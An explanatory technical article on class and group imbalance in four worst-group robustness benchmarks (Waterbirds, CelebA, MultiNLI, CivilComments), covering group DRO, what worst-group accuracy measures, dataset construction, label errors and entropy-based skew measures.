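# Class and group imbalance in worst-group benchmarks: Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments

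## What is a worst-group benchmark, and what does its score measure?

A worst-group benchmark is a labelled dataset for testing whether a classifier works on every kind of example in the dataset. The tester sorts the test examples into groups, measures accuracy on each group and reports the lowest. Researchers use such benchmarks to study models that depend on misleading cues, such as an image classifier that relies on the sea in the background to recognize a gull and fails when the gull stands in a forest.

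Most of this work uses four datasets. Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds, CelebA of celebrity faces, MultiNLI of sentence pairs, and CivilComments of comments from online forums. The first three took their present form in 2019 and the fourth in 2020, and they are still standard. For example, *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) tests a new training method on three of the four.

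### Classes, attributes and groups

In CelebA, the task is to tell from a photograph whether a person has blond hair. The classes are the labels that the model must predict, here blond and not blond. The dataset also records each person's gender, which is the attribute, a second property of the example that the model does not have to predict. A group is all the examples that share one class and one attribute value, so CelebA has four groups: blond women, blond men, non-blond women and non-blond men.

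*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports that 24.2% of the women in the CelebA training set are blond, compared with only 2.0% of the men. Gender therefore helps predict hair colour. An association like this is a spurious correlation if it helps in the training data but does not hold for every group. Knowing that someone is a man makes "not blond" a safer guess, but it also makes a model more likely to misclassify blond men.

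Class imbalance means unequal numbers of examples per class. In CelebA, only 14.9% of the training faces are blond. Attribute imbalance means unequal numbers per attribute value, and it is mild in CelebA, where 58% of the faces are women's. Group imbalance means unequal numbers per group, and it is severe in CelebA, where blond men make up 0.9% of the training set.

A spurious correlation and a class imbalance can push a model towards the same mistake, and it takes some arithmetic to tell them apart. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, split the probability of a class *y*, given an image *x*, into three factors:

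$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

Here $x_{\text{core}}$ stands for the features that are actually relevant to the class (the hair), and *a* for the attribute (gender). The first factor is the evidence from the hair. The second is what gender adds to that evidence, which is where spurious correlation has its effect. The third is how common the class is, so it reflects class imbalance.

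CelebA's training set has 5.7 faces that are not blond for each blond one. Assuming for simplicity that blond hair looks alike on men and women, and that other hair does too, a classifier that ignores gender and maximizes accuracy should answer "blond" only when the hair's appearance is more than 5.7 times as common among blond people as among everyone else. If the classifier uses gender, this threshold drops to 3.1 for women and rises to 48 for men. Gender alone never makes "blond" the better guess, even for a woman, because both thresholds are above 1. The rarity of blond people in the data therefore raises the threshold for men from 1 to 5.7 even if gender has no influence, and the correlation with gender then raises it about eightfold, to 48.

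### Average loss and worst-group loss

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It seeks the parameters θ that make the average loss over all training examples as small as possible, the loss ℓ being a number that grows as the prediction gets further from the right label:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g(\theta)$$

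The second form rearranges the first by group, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group *g* and $L_g$ is their average loss. Each group's weight equals its share of the data. Women who are not blond have 44% of the weight in CelebA, so cutting their average loss by 0.01 lowers the total as much as cutting the average loss on blond men by 0.52. If the two aims conflict, ERM favors the larger group. This is sensible as long as future data have the same mix as the training data. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) points out that ERM assumes they do.

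Large neural networks complicate this account because they can fit every training example. Once the loss is near zero for every group, including blond men, each group's weight in the average hardly matters. The gap between groups then appears only on new photographs. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network of the time, on CelebA until it classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group correctly. On the test set, its accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% in its worst group.

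Idrissi and colleagues use a toy problem to show one way a model can be perfect on a small group in training and fail on it afterwards. They gave a linear classifier a spurious feature, a genuine feature and 1,200 features of pure noise. Under ERM, it separated the large groups by the spurious feature and memorized the few remaining examples by their noise, which doesn't help on new data. Plain ERM can score well above 41.1%, though. With the same architecture in 2021, Idrissi and colleagues got 79.7% after searching over training settings and keeping the version that did best on the worst group of a validation set.

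Sagawa and colleagues proposed to change the objective itself. Their method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), replaces the average over all examples by a maximum over groups:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \max_{g}\; L_g(\theta)$$

Under this formula, the best parameters are those that make the highest average training loss among the groups as low as possible. The formula does not depend on the sizes of the groups. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, shifts weight towards groups whose current loss is high, and scales each update of the network by the weight of the example's group. It needs attribute labels for the training data but not for the examples on which the finished model makes predictions.

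Group DRO builds on distributionally robust optimization, an older approach that prepares a model for the worst case in a set of possible test distributions. Hu and colleagues describe this approach as a game in which an adversary shifts the data, within agreed limits, to make the loss as large as possible, and the learner minimizes that loss. They proved that if the adversary may reweight individual examples freely, up to a general measure of distance from the training data, the game tends to end with the classifier that fits the *training* distribution best, so preparing for the worst case brings no benefit. They therefore proposed building assumptions about the shift into the game. Group DRO does this by letting the adversary change only the proportions of whole groups. Sagawa and colleagues credit Hu and colleagues with an earlier version meant for label shift, a change in class proportions.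 Later critics found that class proportions were also a problem in the benchmarks.

On CelebA, group DRO at first scored 41.1% in the worst group, the same as ERM, because a network that fits every training example already satisfies both objectives. The scores differed only after Sagawa and colleagues added a much stronger penalty on large network weights, which prevented the model from fitting every example. Group DRO then scored 86.7% in the worst group, compared with 37.8% for ERM.

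The testing protocol comes from the same 2019 paper. Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds for it, took CelebA and MultiNLI from earlier work, divided all three into groups by class and attribute, and reported each model's average accuracy and its accuracy in the worst group. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks by Koh and colleagues, added CivilComments as a worst-group test. Researchers have since applied the protocol to newer kinds of models. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) used CelebA to test 194 models that match images to text descriptions, without training any of them on CelebA. The models pretrained on the best of the 24 data sources averaged 86.2% in the worst group, about the same as group DRO reached using CelebA's own class and gender labels.

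### What the score counts

Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is the lowest accuracy over all groups in the test set:

$$\text{WGA}(f) = \min_{(y,a)} \; P\big(f(x) = y \,\big|\, \text{class } y, \text{ attribute } a\big)$$

Which group supplies the minimum depends on the model. It is often the group with the fewest training examples, but it need not be.

All the examples in a group have the same label, so every group lies inside a single class, as *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) spells out. A group's accuracy is therefore a form of recall, which is the fraction of a class's examples that the model assigns to that class. Accuracy on blond men is the recall of "blond" among men, and accuracy on women who are not blond is the recall of "not blond" among women. WGA is the lowest recall of any class at any value of the attribute, and Yang and colleagues describe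 it in much the same terms.

A program that answers "not blond" to every photograph in CelebA's test set is right 86.7% of the time, because only 2,660 of the 19,962 faces are blond. Its accuracy is 100% in the two groups that are not blond and zero in the two that are, so its WGA is zero. Flipping a fair coin also ignores the photograph, but it gets about half of every group right, for a WGA of about 50%. That is about nine points higher than the WGA of the 2019 network, whose average accuracy is 94.8%.

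False alarms, where the model labels a non-blond person blond, lower accuracy only on the non-blond group in which they occur. Each one lowers it very little, because CelebA's non-blond groups are large. A classifier that is right on exactly 90% of each group has a WGA of 90%, which would be an excellent result. On the test set, it correctly identifies 162 of the 180 blond men but also labels about 750 other men blond, so fewer than one in five of the men it labels blond actually are.

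A second classifier whose only errors are 27 misclassified blond men would have a WGA of 85%. It would rank below the first, even though the first makes nearly 2,000 errors.

Worst-group accuracy (WGA) does not measure precision, which here is the share of a model's "blond" answers that are correct. Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets and plotted WGA against other measures. On the datasets they show, models with higher WGA tended to have lower worst-case precision. Leaving precision out does have an advantage. Recall within a group does not depend on the sizes of the other groups, so it can carry over to a population with a different mix of groups, whereas precision changes with the mix. Whether 162 correct answers justify 750 false alarms depends on what the classifier is for.

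Many papers treat the score as more than a measure of recall. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) calls WGA the standard metric for whether models use spurious correlations, and treats a large drop from average to worst-group accuracy as strong evidence that they do. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, says WGA will be high if a model does not exploit the spurious attribute. The program that always answers "not blond" is a counterexample to both. It ignores gender and everything else in its input, yet its WGA is zero and the drop is 86.7 points. A better sign of dependence on gender would be a difference between two groups of the *same* class, such as high recall for blond women and low recall for blond men, but WGA includes at most one of those two numbers.

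A high score is also not enough to conclude that a model is free of the attribute. In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) trained a network on CelebA with group DRO and got a WGA of 86.3%. They then froze everything except the final layer and trained a new final layer on the ordinary, skewed data. WGA fell to 40.7%, nearly the same as for a network trained with ERM throughout (40.0%), and a separate classifier predicted the person's gender from the frozen features with 92.5% accuracy. Deng and colleagues caution that although the network still contained information about gender, this does not prove that the original final layer used it.

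Suppose a new training method raises WGA on CelebA from 40% to 80%. The model may now classify by hair alone. Or it may rely on gender as much as before but predict "blond" more readily for everyone. It would then classify many more blond men correctly and mislabel more non-blond people, but the non-blond groups can lose some accuracy without becoming the worst group. WGA would rise in either case, so it can't show by itself whether the model has stopped using gender.

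## How were the four datasets made, and how lopsided is each?

All four benchmarks reuse other researchers' existing collections. Researchers turn a collection into a worst-group benchmark by choosing a class and an attribute from its labels or, for Waterbirds, by adding the attribute artificially. Group sizes depend partly on that choice and partly on what the original collectors gathered. In Waterbirds, for instance, the link between birds and backgrounds was created deliberately, while the shortage of waterbirds was unintentionally carried over from the original collection.

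The table below gives the number of examples in each group. CivilComments has several versions, and the table uses the one that merges all identity labels into a single attribute.

| Dataset | Group | Training | Share of training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 467 | 2,255 |
| | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 466 | 2,255 |
| | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 133 | 642 |
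| | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA | Not blond, woman | 71,629 | 44.0% | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| | Not blond, man | 66,874 | 41.1% | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| | Blond, woman | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| | Blond, man | 1,387 | 0.9% | 182 | 180 |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction, no negation | 57,498 | 27.9% | 22,814 | 34,597 |
| | Contradiction, negation | 11,158 | 5.4% | 4,634 | 6,655 |
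| | Entailment, no negation | 67,376 | 32.7% | 26,949 | 40,496 |
| | Entailment, negation | 1,521 | 0.7% | 613 | 886 |
| | Neutral, no negation | 66,630 | 32.3% | 26,655 | 39,930 |
| | Neutral, negation | 1,992 | 1.0% | 797 | 1,148 |
| CivilComments (merged) | Not toxic, no identity | 148,186 | 55.1% | 25,159 | 74,780 |
| | Not toxic, identity | 90,337 | 33.6% | 14,966 | 43,778 |
| | Toxic, identity | 17,784 | 6.6% | 2,944 | 8,769 |
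| | Toxic, no identity | 12,731 | 4.7% | 2,111 | 6,455 |

The training counts come from Idrissi and colleagues, with the Waterbirds labels corrected. The other Waterbirds counts come from *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a network's internal representation of an image. For the first three datasets, the group counts add up to the split sizes that Yang and colleagues list.

In the training data, the largest group is 62 times the size of the smallest in Waterbirds, 52 times in CelebA, 44 times in MultiNLI and 12 times in the merged CivilComments. The order is different for class imbalance, which is greatest in CivilComments, where 11.3% of comments are toxic. Blond people make up 14.9% of CelebA and waterbirds make up 23.2% of Waterbirds, while MultiNLI's three classes each have a third of the examples.

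### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds from the Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 dataset (CUB), a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph comes with the species name and a mask marking the bird's pixels. They used the masks to cut out the birds, then pasted them onto pictures from Places, a collection of scene photographs. The land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests, and the water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes. A classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the attribute.

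A bird counts as a waterbird if its species is on a list of seabirds (albatrosses, auklets, cormorants, frigatebirds, fulmars, gulls, jaegers, kittiwakes, pelicans, puffins and terns) or waterfowl (gadwalls, grebes, mallards, mergansers, guillemots and the Pacific loon). Every other bird counts as a landbird. *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021), which follows this division, has 36 seabird species and 9 waterfowl species. The class imbalance in Waterbirds comes from the mix of species in CUB, where these 45 species are 22.5% of the 200 species and waterbirds make up 22.6% of the photographs.

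Sagawa and colleagues deliberately correlated bird type with background, putting 95% of the training waterbirds on water and 95% of the training landbirds on land. Because the training set has 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird, the remaining 5% comes to 184 landbirds on water but only 56 waterbirds on land. If the classes were equal and the total unchanged, each of these two groups would have about 120 images, so class imbalance roughly halves the size of the smallest group.

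Sagawa and colleagues kept CUB's split of 5,994 training and 5,794 test photographs, and set aside a random fifth of the training photographs for validation. In the validation and test sets, they put half of each class on each background. Under the 95% rule, the test set would have had about 64 waterbirds on land instead of 642, and the validation set about 13 instead of 133, which is too few to measure accuracy well. They could balance the groups this way only for Waterbirds, because it was the only dataset where they could make new examples of the rare groups.

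The validation and test sets are balanced by background but not by class, although *SwordBench* describes them as balanced. Waterbirds make up only 22.2% of each set, so a program that always answers "landbird" is right on 77.8% of the test images.

The different mix of groups in the test set also affects average accuracy. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land make up half of the test images but only 5% of the training images. Sagawa and colleagues therefore report an average that weights each group's test accuracy by its share of the *training* set. Suppose a model is right on 99% of the images in each group where bird and background match, and on 70% in each of the other two groups. Its average accuracy is 97.5% with this weighting and 84.5% without it. WGA is 70% either way, so the weighting nearly doubles the gap between average and WGA, from 14.5 to 27.5 points. This matters when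 researchers treat the gap as a sign that a model relies on the background.

*AIM* (2025), a paper on making image classifiers easier to interpret, lists a harder version, Waterbirds-100%, alongside the usual Waterbirds-95%. In the 100% version, every training waterbird is on water and every training landbird is on land. Two of the four groups therefore have no training examples, so resampling can balance the classes but not the groups.

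Bird and background are hard to separate even in the 95% version. *SwordBench* sought a direction in a network's internal representation that stands for "water background". When computed from randomly chosen images, the direction tracked the bird instead, which is unsurprising when 85% of the training images with a water background show a waterbird. *SwordBench* fixed this by comparing images within one class, such as waterbirds on water with waterbirds on land.

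#### Two misprints

In the table of training counts by Idrissi and colleagues, the row labels and the column headings for Waterbirds are both swapped. The 3,498 images listed as waterbirds on water actually show landbirds on land, and the 76.8% given as the share of waterbirds is the share of landbirds. Correcting only the row labels would still leave the 3,498 images wrongly listed as landbirds on water.

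The text of the same paper describes the attribute as whether the bird is in its natural habitat. This definition yields the same four groups, but 95% of the training birds in both classes are in their habitat, so the attribute would not correlate with class. The attribute has to be the background for the spurious correlation to exist.

The other mistake is in the number of test landbirds on each background, which is sometimes given as 2,225 instead of 2,255. Each background also has 642 test waterbirds, and only 2,255 landbirds per background brings the total to 5,794, the size of CUB's test set.

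#### Label errors

Some of CUB's species labels are wrong. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020), a study of how computers tell similar species and products apart, used a corrected set of labels. It dropped 252 photographs, 2.1% of the total, because their corrected labels were not among CUB's 200 categories. Most confusions between species probably don't matter in Waterbirds, since a sparrow mislabeled as another kind of sparrow is still a landbird.

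A more serious error affects whole species. In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) reported that Waterbirds labels some landbirds as waterbirds because their names are similar, and they released a corrected version. The list of seabirds in *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* includes the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee, none of which lives on water. The likely cause is a search for "tern" in species names, which also matches "Eastern" and "Western".

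CUB has about 59 photographs per species, so these three species should account for about 177 of the 2,663 waterbirds, or one in 15. A model that classified every bird by its real habitat would lose about seven points of accuracy in each waterbird group. The three species carry the same wrong label in training, so a network can still score above 93% in these groups by learning the mistake, such as classifying a meadowlark as a waterbird.

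Even after the correction, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) still labelled the three species "water" when they built a new test from CUB's original photographs for *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*. The test is for methods that correct individual answers from a model that handles both images and text. To find answers to correct, they asked the model whether each bird was a land or water bird and kept 500 photographs where its answer differed from the label. This selection favours mislabelled birds, because a model that rightly calls a meadowlark a land bird appears to be wrong. Some of the 500 corrections may therefore teach the model an error.

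### CelebA

Liu and colleagues released CelebA in 2015 for research on recognizing facial attributes. It contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. Each photograph has 40 yes-or-no labels, such as "smiling", "eyeglasses" and "bald". Researchers choose which label to use as the class because CelebA has no official task. Sagawa and colleagues chose blond hair as the class and "male" as the attribute, while *SwordBench* uses "male" as the class and the other 39 labels as attributes.

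Sagawa and colleagues kept CelebA's own split into training, validation and test sets, in which no person appears in more than one set. Unlike with Waterbirds, they could not create more examples of the rare group, so the test set is about as skewed as the training set. Blond people are 15.4% of the validation faces and 13.3% of the test faces, and blond men are about 0.9% of each. The test set has only 180 photographs of blond men, so a single photograph changes that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

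The second class contains every face without the "blond" label, although several papers, including those of Sagawa and colleagues and Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, call it "dark" hair. According to the counts in *SwordBench*, 23.9% of the training faces have the label for black hair, 20.4% for brown and 4.2% for gray. Adding the blond faces brings the total to 63.4%, so at least 36.6% of the faces have no hair-colour label. These presumably include people who are bald or wear hats, as well as people whose hair colour the labellers could not determine.

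#### How good are the labels?

The original CelebA paper attributes the dataset's labels only to "a professional labeling company", without describing the procedure or estimating its accuracy, according to *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022). *MAAD-Face* (2020) had earlier compared the labels with the judgments of human evaluators and put their accuracy at 85% across the attributes.

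Wu and colleagues first measured how well people agree on such labels by having two annotators independently label 1,000 random CelebA faces. The annotators disagreed about gender on 23 faces and about blond hair on 101. A 10% disagreement rate is high for such a rare class, since an annotator who never chose "blond" would disagree with CelebA's training labels on about 149 faces in 1,000.

A second check used the dataset's own labels. Photographs from the web often include duplicates, perhaps with different brightness or cropping, and consistent labelling would give both copies the same labels. Wu and colleagues found candidate pairs with face-recognition software and inspected them by eye, which left 5,068 pairs. The labels for blond hair conflicted in 112 pairs and those for gender in 12.

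The 112 conflicts are a small part of all pairs, but they affect the rare class more. The pairs contain 1,606 faces labeled blond and 8,530 labeled not blond, so 7% of the blond faces have a copy that CelebA labels as not blond, while only 1.3% of the others have a copy labeled as blond. If the rest of the dataset is similarly inconsistent, some of the errors counted against a model on blond men are probably disagreements about what "blond" means.

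Wu and colleagues also checked 12 labels for accuracy, choosing those on which their annotators had agreed at least 95% of the time. Gender met that threshold, but blond hair did not. For each label, two people relabelled at least 500 faces with each original value, such as "male" and "not male", discussed their disagreements and compared their consensus with CelebA's label. They judged 4.2% of the "male" labels and 0.18% of the "not male" labels to be wrong.

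A gender error rate of 4.2% could have a large effect on CelebA's small group of blond men. Women in CelebA are about 12 times as likely as men to be blond, so women mislabeled as men are likely to inflate that group. If 4.2% of the 68,261 training faces labeled "male" show women, and these women are blond as often as other women, then about 700 of the 1,387 "blond men" are women.

That estimate is probably too high. The auditors judged cropped faces, whereas the labelling company may have seen whole photographs. Random errors at a rate of 4.2% should also have produced nearly 190 gender conflicts among the duplicate pairs, unless the company tended to repeat its errors on both copies, but there were only 12. Even an error rate of 1%, though, would mislabel about 165 women as blond men, which is 12% of that group, and a method that gives the group extra weight would give those wrong labels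 the same extra weight.

### MultiNLI

MultiNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference dataset, tests whether a program understands how two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, relate. The hypothesis can follow from the premise (entailment), conflict with it (contradiction) or be possible but not certain (neutral). If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field," then "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "The dogs are chasing a stick" is neutral and "The dogs are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction.

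Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. For each premise, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true given the premise, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true, so the three classes are almost exactly equal in size. This procedure also led to the spurious correlation, because workers rely on habits when they have to write sentences quickly.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) studied these habits in MultiNLI and in SNLI, an older dataset made the same way. For entailments, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", or an exact number with "some" or "at least". For neutral sentences, they added a cause, a purpose or an adjective that the premise did not mention. For contradictions, they often just negated something. In MultiNLI, "no" appears in 7.6% of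 the contradictions and "never" in 5.0%.

Gururangan and colleagues tested how much these habits reveal about the label by training a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It represented each sentence by its words and pairs of neighbouring words. Without the premise, a classifier should do no better than always naming the most common class, which is right 35.4% of the time on MultiNLI's main test set. Their classifier was right 53.9% of the time on that set and 67.0% of the time on SNLI.

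They then split the test sets into pairs this classifier got right ("easy") and pairs it got wrong ("hard"), and tested three of the best models of the time on each part. On MultiNLI, the strongest model was right on 87.6% of the easy pairs and 64.1% of the hard ones. These models predate BERT, the language model that became the standard on this benchmark, so the exact gap is weak evidence about later systems, but the clues are still in the data.

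#### From habits to groups

Sagawa and colleagues turned one of these clues into an attribute. They marked a pair as containing negation if its hypothesis contained "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The attribute's two values and the three classes give six groups.

By this definition, 16.3% of the training contradictions contain negation, compared with 2.2% of the entailments and 2.9% of the neutral pairs. Of all pairs with negation, 76.1% are contradictions. A model that relies on negation will therefore tend to fail on the 1,521 entailments and 1,992 neutral pairs that contain one of the four words. These two groups are small mainly because only 7.1% of the training pairs contain negation. Class imbalance does not contribute, since the classes are equal in size.

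The list of negation words is short and omits "not". Gururangan and colleagues illustrate the habit with an SNLI sentence saying that a woman is *not* taking money for her sticks, but the benchmark's rule would label that sentence "no negation". The "no negation" groups thus include many sentences that readers would call negated, including those with "isn't" or "don't". Idrissi and colleagues say they kept the limited list to keep their results comparable with earlier ones.

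The four negation words also capture only a small part of the information about the label in the hypotheses. A rule that answers "contradiction" if one of them appears and "entailment" otherwise is right on 38.1% of the training set, compared with 33.4% for always answering "entailment". That gain is less than 5 points, whereas the classifier of Gururangan and colleagues, which used all the words in the hypothesis, gained 18.5 points over the most common class. A model could therefore ignore negation, score well on every group and still rely on other patterns created by the crowd workers' habits.

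Removing the offending examples is not a simple fix either. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in entailments and neutral pairs, and so create a new clue in the opposite direction. They suggest balancing such clues across the classes instead. They also stress that the clues do not make any single example wrong, so the problem with MultiNLI differs from the mislabelled birds in Waterbirds.

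For the benchmark, Sagawa and colleagues pooled MultiNLI's training and development sets, shuffled them and split them again, with half for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. They left out pairs on which the annotators had reached no consensus. The original split used about 90% of the examples for training, and its official test labels were available only through an online competition, which did not report accuracy by group. The new, larger test set contains 886 entailments with negation, nearly five times as many examples as CelebA's smallest test group. But a model trained on the new split sees about half as many pairs as one trained on the original, so their average accuracies are not directly comparable.

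### CivilComments

Borkan and colleagues released CivilComments in 2019 to study bias in programs that detect abusive language. The comments come from a commenting system of the same name, which independent news sites used until 2017. The task is to decide whether a comment is toxic, which roughly means rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. A program may learn to treat the mention of a group, such as Muslims or gay people, as a sign of toxicity, because many of the toxic comments it was trained on attack those groups.

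Several crowd workers rated each comment in CivilComments, and the dataset records the fraction who found it toxic. In *WILDS*, Koh and colleagues label a comment toxic if at least half of its raters found it toxic, so a comment that four out of ten found toxic is labelled "not toxic". Only 11.3% of the training comments are labelled toxic, partly because of this cut-off, and a lower one would make the classes less unequal. The resulting labels also don't distinguish comments that split the raters almost evenly from clear cases.

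Raters also marked which identities a comment mentions, and *WILDS* applies the same cut-off of one half. The eight identity labels are male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. These labels describe the comment's content, not its author. The *WILDS* version has 448,000 comments. Koh and colleagues randomly assigned whole news articles to the training, validation or test set, so that all comments on an article stay in the same set.

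#### Four groups or sixteen

The eight labels do not fit a scheme of one attribute per example, because a comment can mention several identities or none. Researchers handle this in different ways, so papers that report a score on "CivilComments" do not all measure the same thing.

The simplest solution is to merge the labels into one attribute that records whether a comment mentions any of the eight identities. With two classes, this makes four groups, the ones in the table at the start of this section. Idrissi and colleagues call this the coarse version and use it to train group DRO. The smallest group is toxic comments that mention no identity, which is not the group that the concern about bias would suggest. There are 12,731 of them, compared with 17,784 toxic comments that mention an identity, even though most comments in the dataset mention none.

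*WILDS* instead computes accuracy separately for the toxic and the non-toxic comments that mention each identity, which makes sixteen groups. These groups overlap, so a comment about Black women belongs to both a "Black" group and a "female" group. Comments that mention no identity belong to none of the sixteen.

| Identity mentioned | Training, not toxic | Training, toxic | Toxic share in training | Test, not toxic | Test, toxic |
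|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 25,373 | 4,437 | 14.9% | 12,092 | 2,203 |
| Female | 31,282 | 4,962 | 13.7% | 14,179 | 2,270 |
| LGBTQ | 6,155 | 2,265 | 26.9% | 3,210 | 1,216 |
| Christian | 24,292 | 2,446 | 9.1% | 12,101 | 1,260 |
| Muslim | 10,829 | 3,125 | 22.4% | 5,355 | 1,627 |
| Other religions | 5,541 | 1,003 | 15.3% | 2,980 | 520 |
| Black | 6,785 | 3,111 | 31.4% | 3,335 | 1,537 |
| White | 12,016 | 4,682 | 28.0% | 5,723 | 2,246 |

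Merging the identities hides large differences between them. In the coarse version, 16.4% of the training comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 7.9% of those that mention none. But the share is 31.4% for comments that mention Black people and only 9.1% for comments that mention Christians, which is below the 11.3% for the whole dataset. A model that used identity as a clue would therefore need to adjust its predictions by very different amounts depending on the identity. For every identity, fewer than half of the comments are toxic, so the identity alone never makes "toxic" the better guess.

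Merging also hides how small some of the groups are. The smallest training group in the coarse version has 12,731 comments. The smallest of the sixteen unmerged groups, toxic comments that mention other religions, has 1,003, and the largest of the sixteen is 31 times that size.

#### The version in SubpopBench

Yang and colleagues use a third version of CivilComments in SubpopBench, the benchmark collection that accompanies their paper. They list 148,304 training examples, compared with 269,038 in *WILDS*, because they handle overlapping groups differently. The sixteen training groups in the table add up to exactly 148,304, so the SubpopBench version must contain each comment once for every identity it mentions. The test groups also add up to the listed total of 71,854.

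The SubpopBench version of CivilComments drops the 160,917 training comments that mention no identity. The remaining 108,121 comments appear 1.37 times each on average, and a comment that mentions three identities influences training three times as much as a comment that mentions one. Toxic examples make up 17.6% of the training data, compared with 11.3% in *WILDS*, so methods have less class imbalance to correct.

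Scores from the versions are therefore not interchangeable. The coarse version includes toxic comments that mention no identity, and a model that has learned to associate identities with toxicity may do worst on those. The sixteen groups leave these comments out, but they show when a model fails on one identity and does well on the other seven, which an average over all eight can hide. The number of training examples, 269,038 or 148,304, identifies the SubpopBench version, but it does not distinguish four groups from sixteen in the *WILDS* version, because both groupings use the same comments.

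## How closely does class imbalance track group imbalance?

Making the classes equal in size removes nearly all of the group imbalance in the four-group version of CivilComments, much less of it in CelebA and Waterbirds, and none in MultiNLI. The results differ because a group can be small when its class is rare, when its attribute value is rare (as negation is in MultiNLI), or when the two seldom occur together. Blond men are scarce in CelebA because few people in the dataset are blond and few of those people are men.

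### Entropy and mutual information

Yang and colleagues measure each kind of skew with a number between 0 and 1. For class imbalance they start from entropy, which is the uncertainty about the class of a randomly chosen example:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_{y} p(y)\,\log_2 p(y)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the share of examples in class *y*, and the result is in bits. Two equal classes give 1 bit, as a fair coin does, and a dataset with only one class gives 0. With *k* equal classes the entropy is $\log_2 k$, so dividing by that number puts datasets with two and three classes on the same scale:

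$$\text{norm } H(Y) = \frac{H(Y)}{\log_2 k}$$

A normalized entropy of 1 means the classes are equal in size, and lower values mean more imbalance. The same formula measures attribute imbalance when applied to the attribute.

For spurious correlation they use mutual information, the amount by which knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the class. They then scale it by the average of the two entropies:

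$$I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A), \qquad \text{norm } I(A;Y) = \frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(Y)+H(A)}$$

$H(Y \mid A)$ is the average uncertainty about the class once the attribute is known. Normalized mutual information is 0 if the attribute and class are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other.

In CelebA's training set, the entropy of hair color, the class, is 0.608 bits. It is 0.80 bits among women, 24.2% of whom are blond, and 0.14 bits among men, 2.0% of whom are blond. The average, weighted by the numbers of women and men, is 0.524 bits, so the mutual information between gender and hair color is 0.084 bits. The entropy of gender is 0.981 bits, which makes the normalized mutual information 2 × 0.084 / (0.608 + 0.981), or 0.11.

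The table shows the same calculation for all four training sets and the types of shift that Yang and colleagues assign to each dataset.

| Dataset | Normalized mutual information | Normalized entropy of class | Normalized entropy of attribute | Assigned shift types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.82 | Spurious correlation, attribute imbalance, class imbalance |
| CelebA | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.98 | Spurious correlation, class imbalance |
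| MultiNLI | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.37 | Attribute imbalance |
| CivilComments (merged) | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.97 | Attribute imbalance, class imbalance |

Yang and colleagues publish the same values for the first three datasets, except that they give 0.99 for the classes of MultiNLI. For CivilComments, they measured their own version, which has eight identities. They list its normalized entropies as 0.67 for the class and 0.93 for the attribute, and its normalized mutual information as 0.02, although the value calculated from its group counts is about 0.014.

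Waterbirds differs from the other benchmarks because its background nearly determines the class. Of the training birds on water, 85.2% are waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of those on land. Predicting the class from the background alone would be right on 95.0% of the training images, compared with 76.8% for always predicting "landbird". In CelebA and CivilComments, the attribute changes the probability of each class, but the most likely class is the same for every attribute value.

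MultiNLI's value is low instead because negation is rare. When negation appears, it is a strong clue, lowering the uncertainty about the class from 1.58 to 1.03 bits. But only 7% of the pairs contain it, and its absence from the rest gives almost no information. Mutual information averages over all examples, so a strong but rare clue gets a low value. WGA does not weight groups by size, so a model that fails on entailments with negation gets a low score however rare they are.

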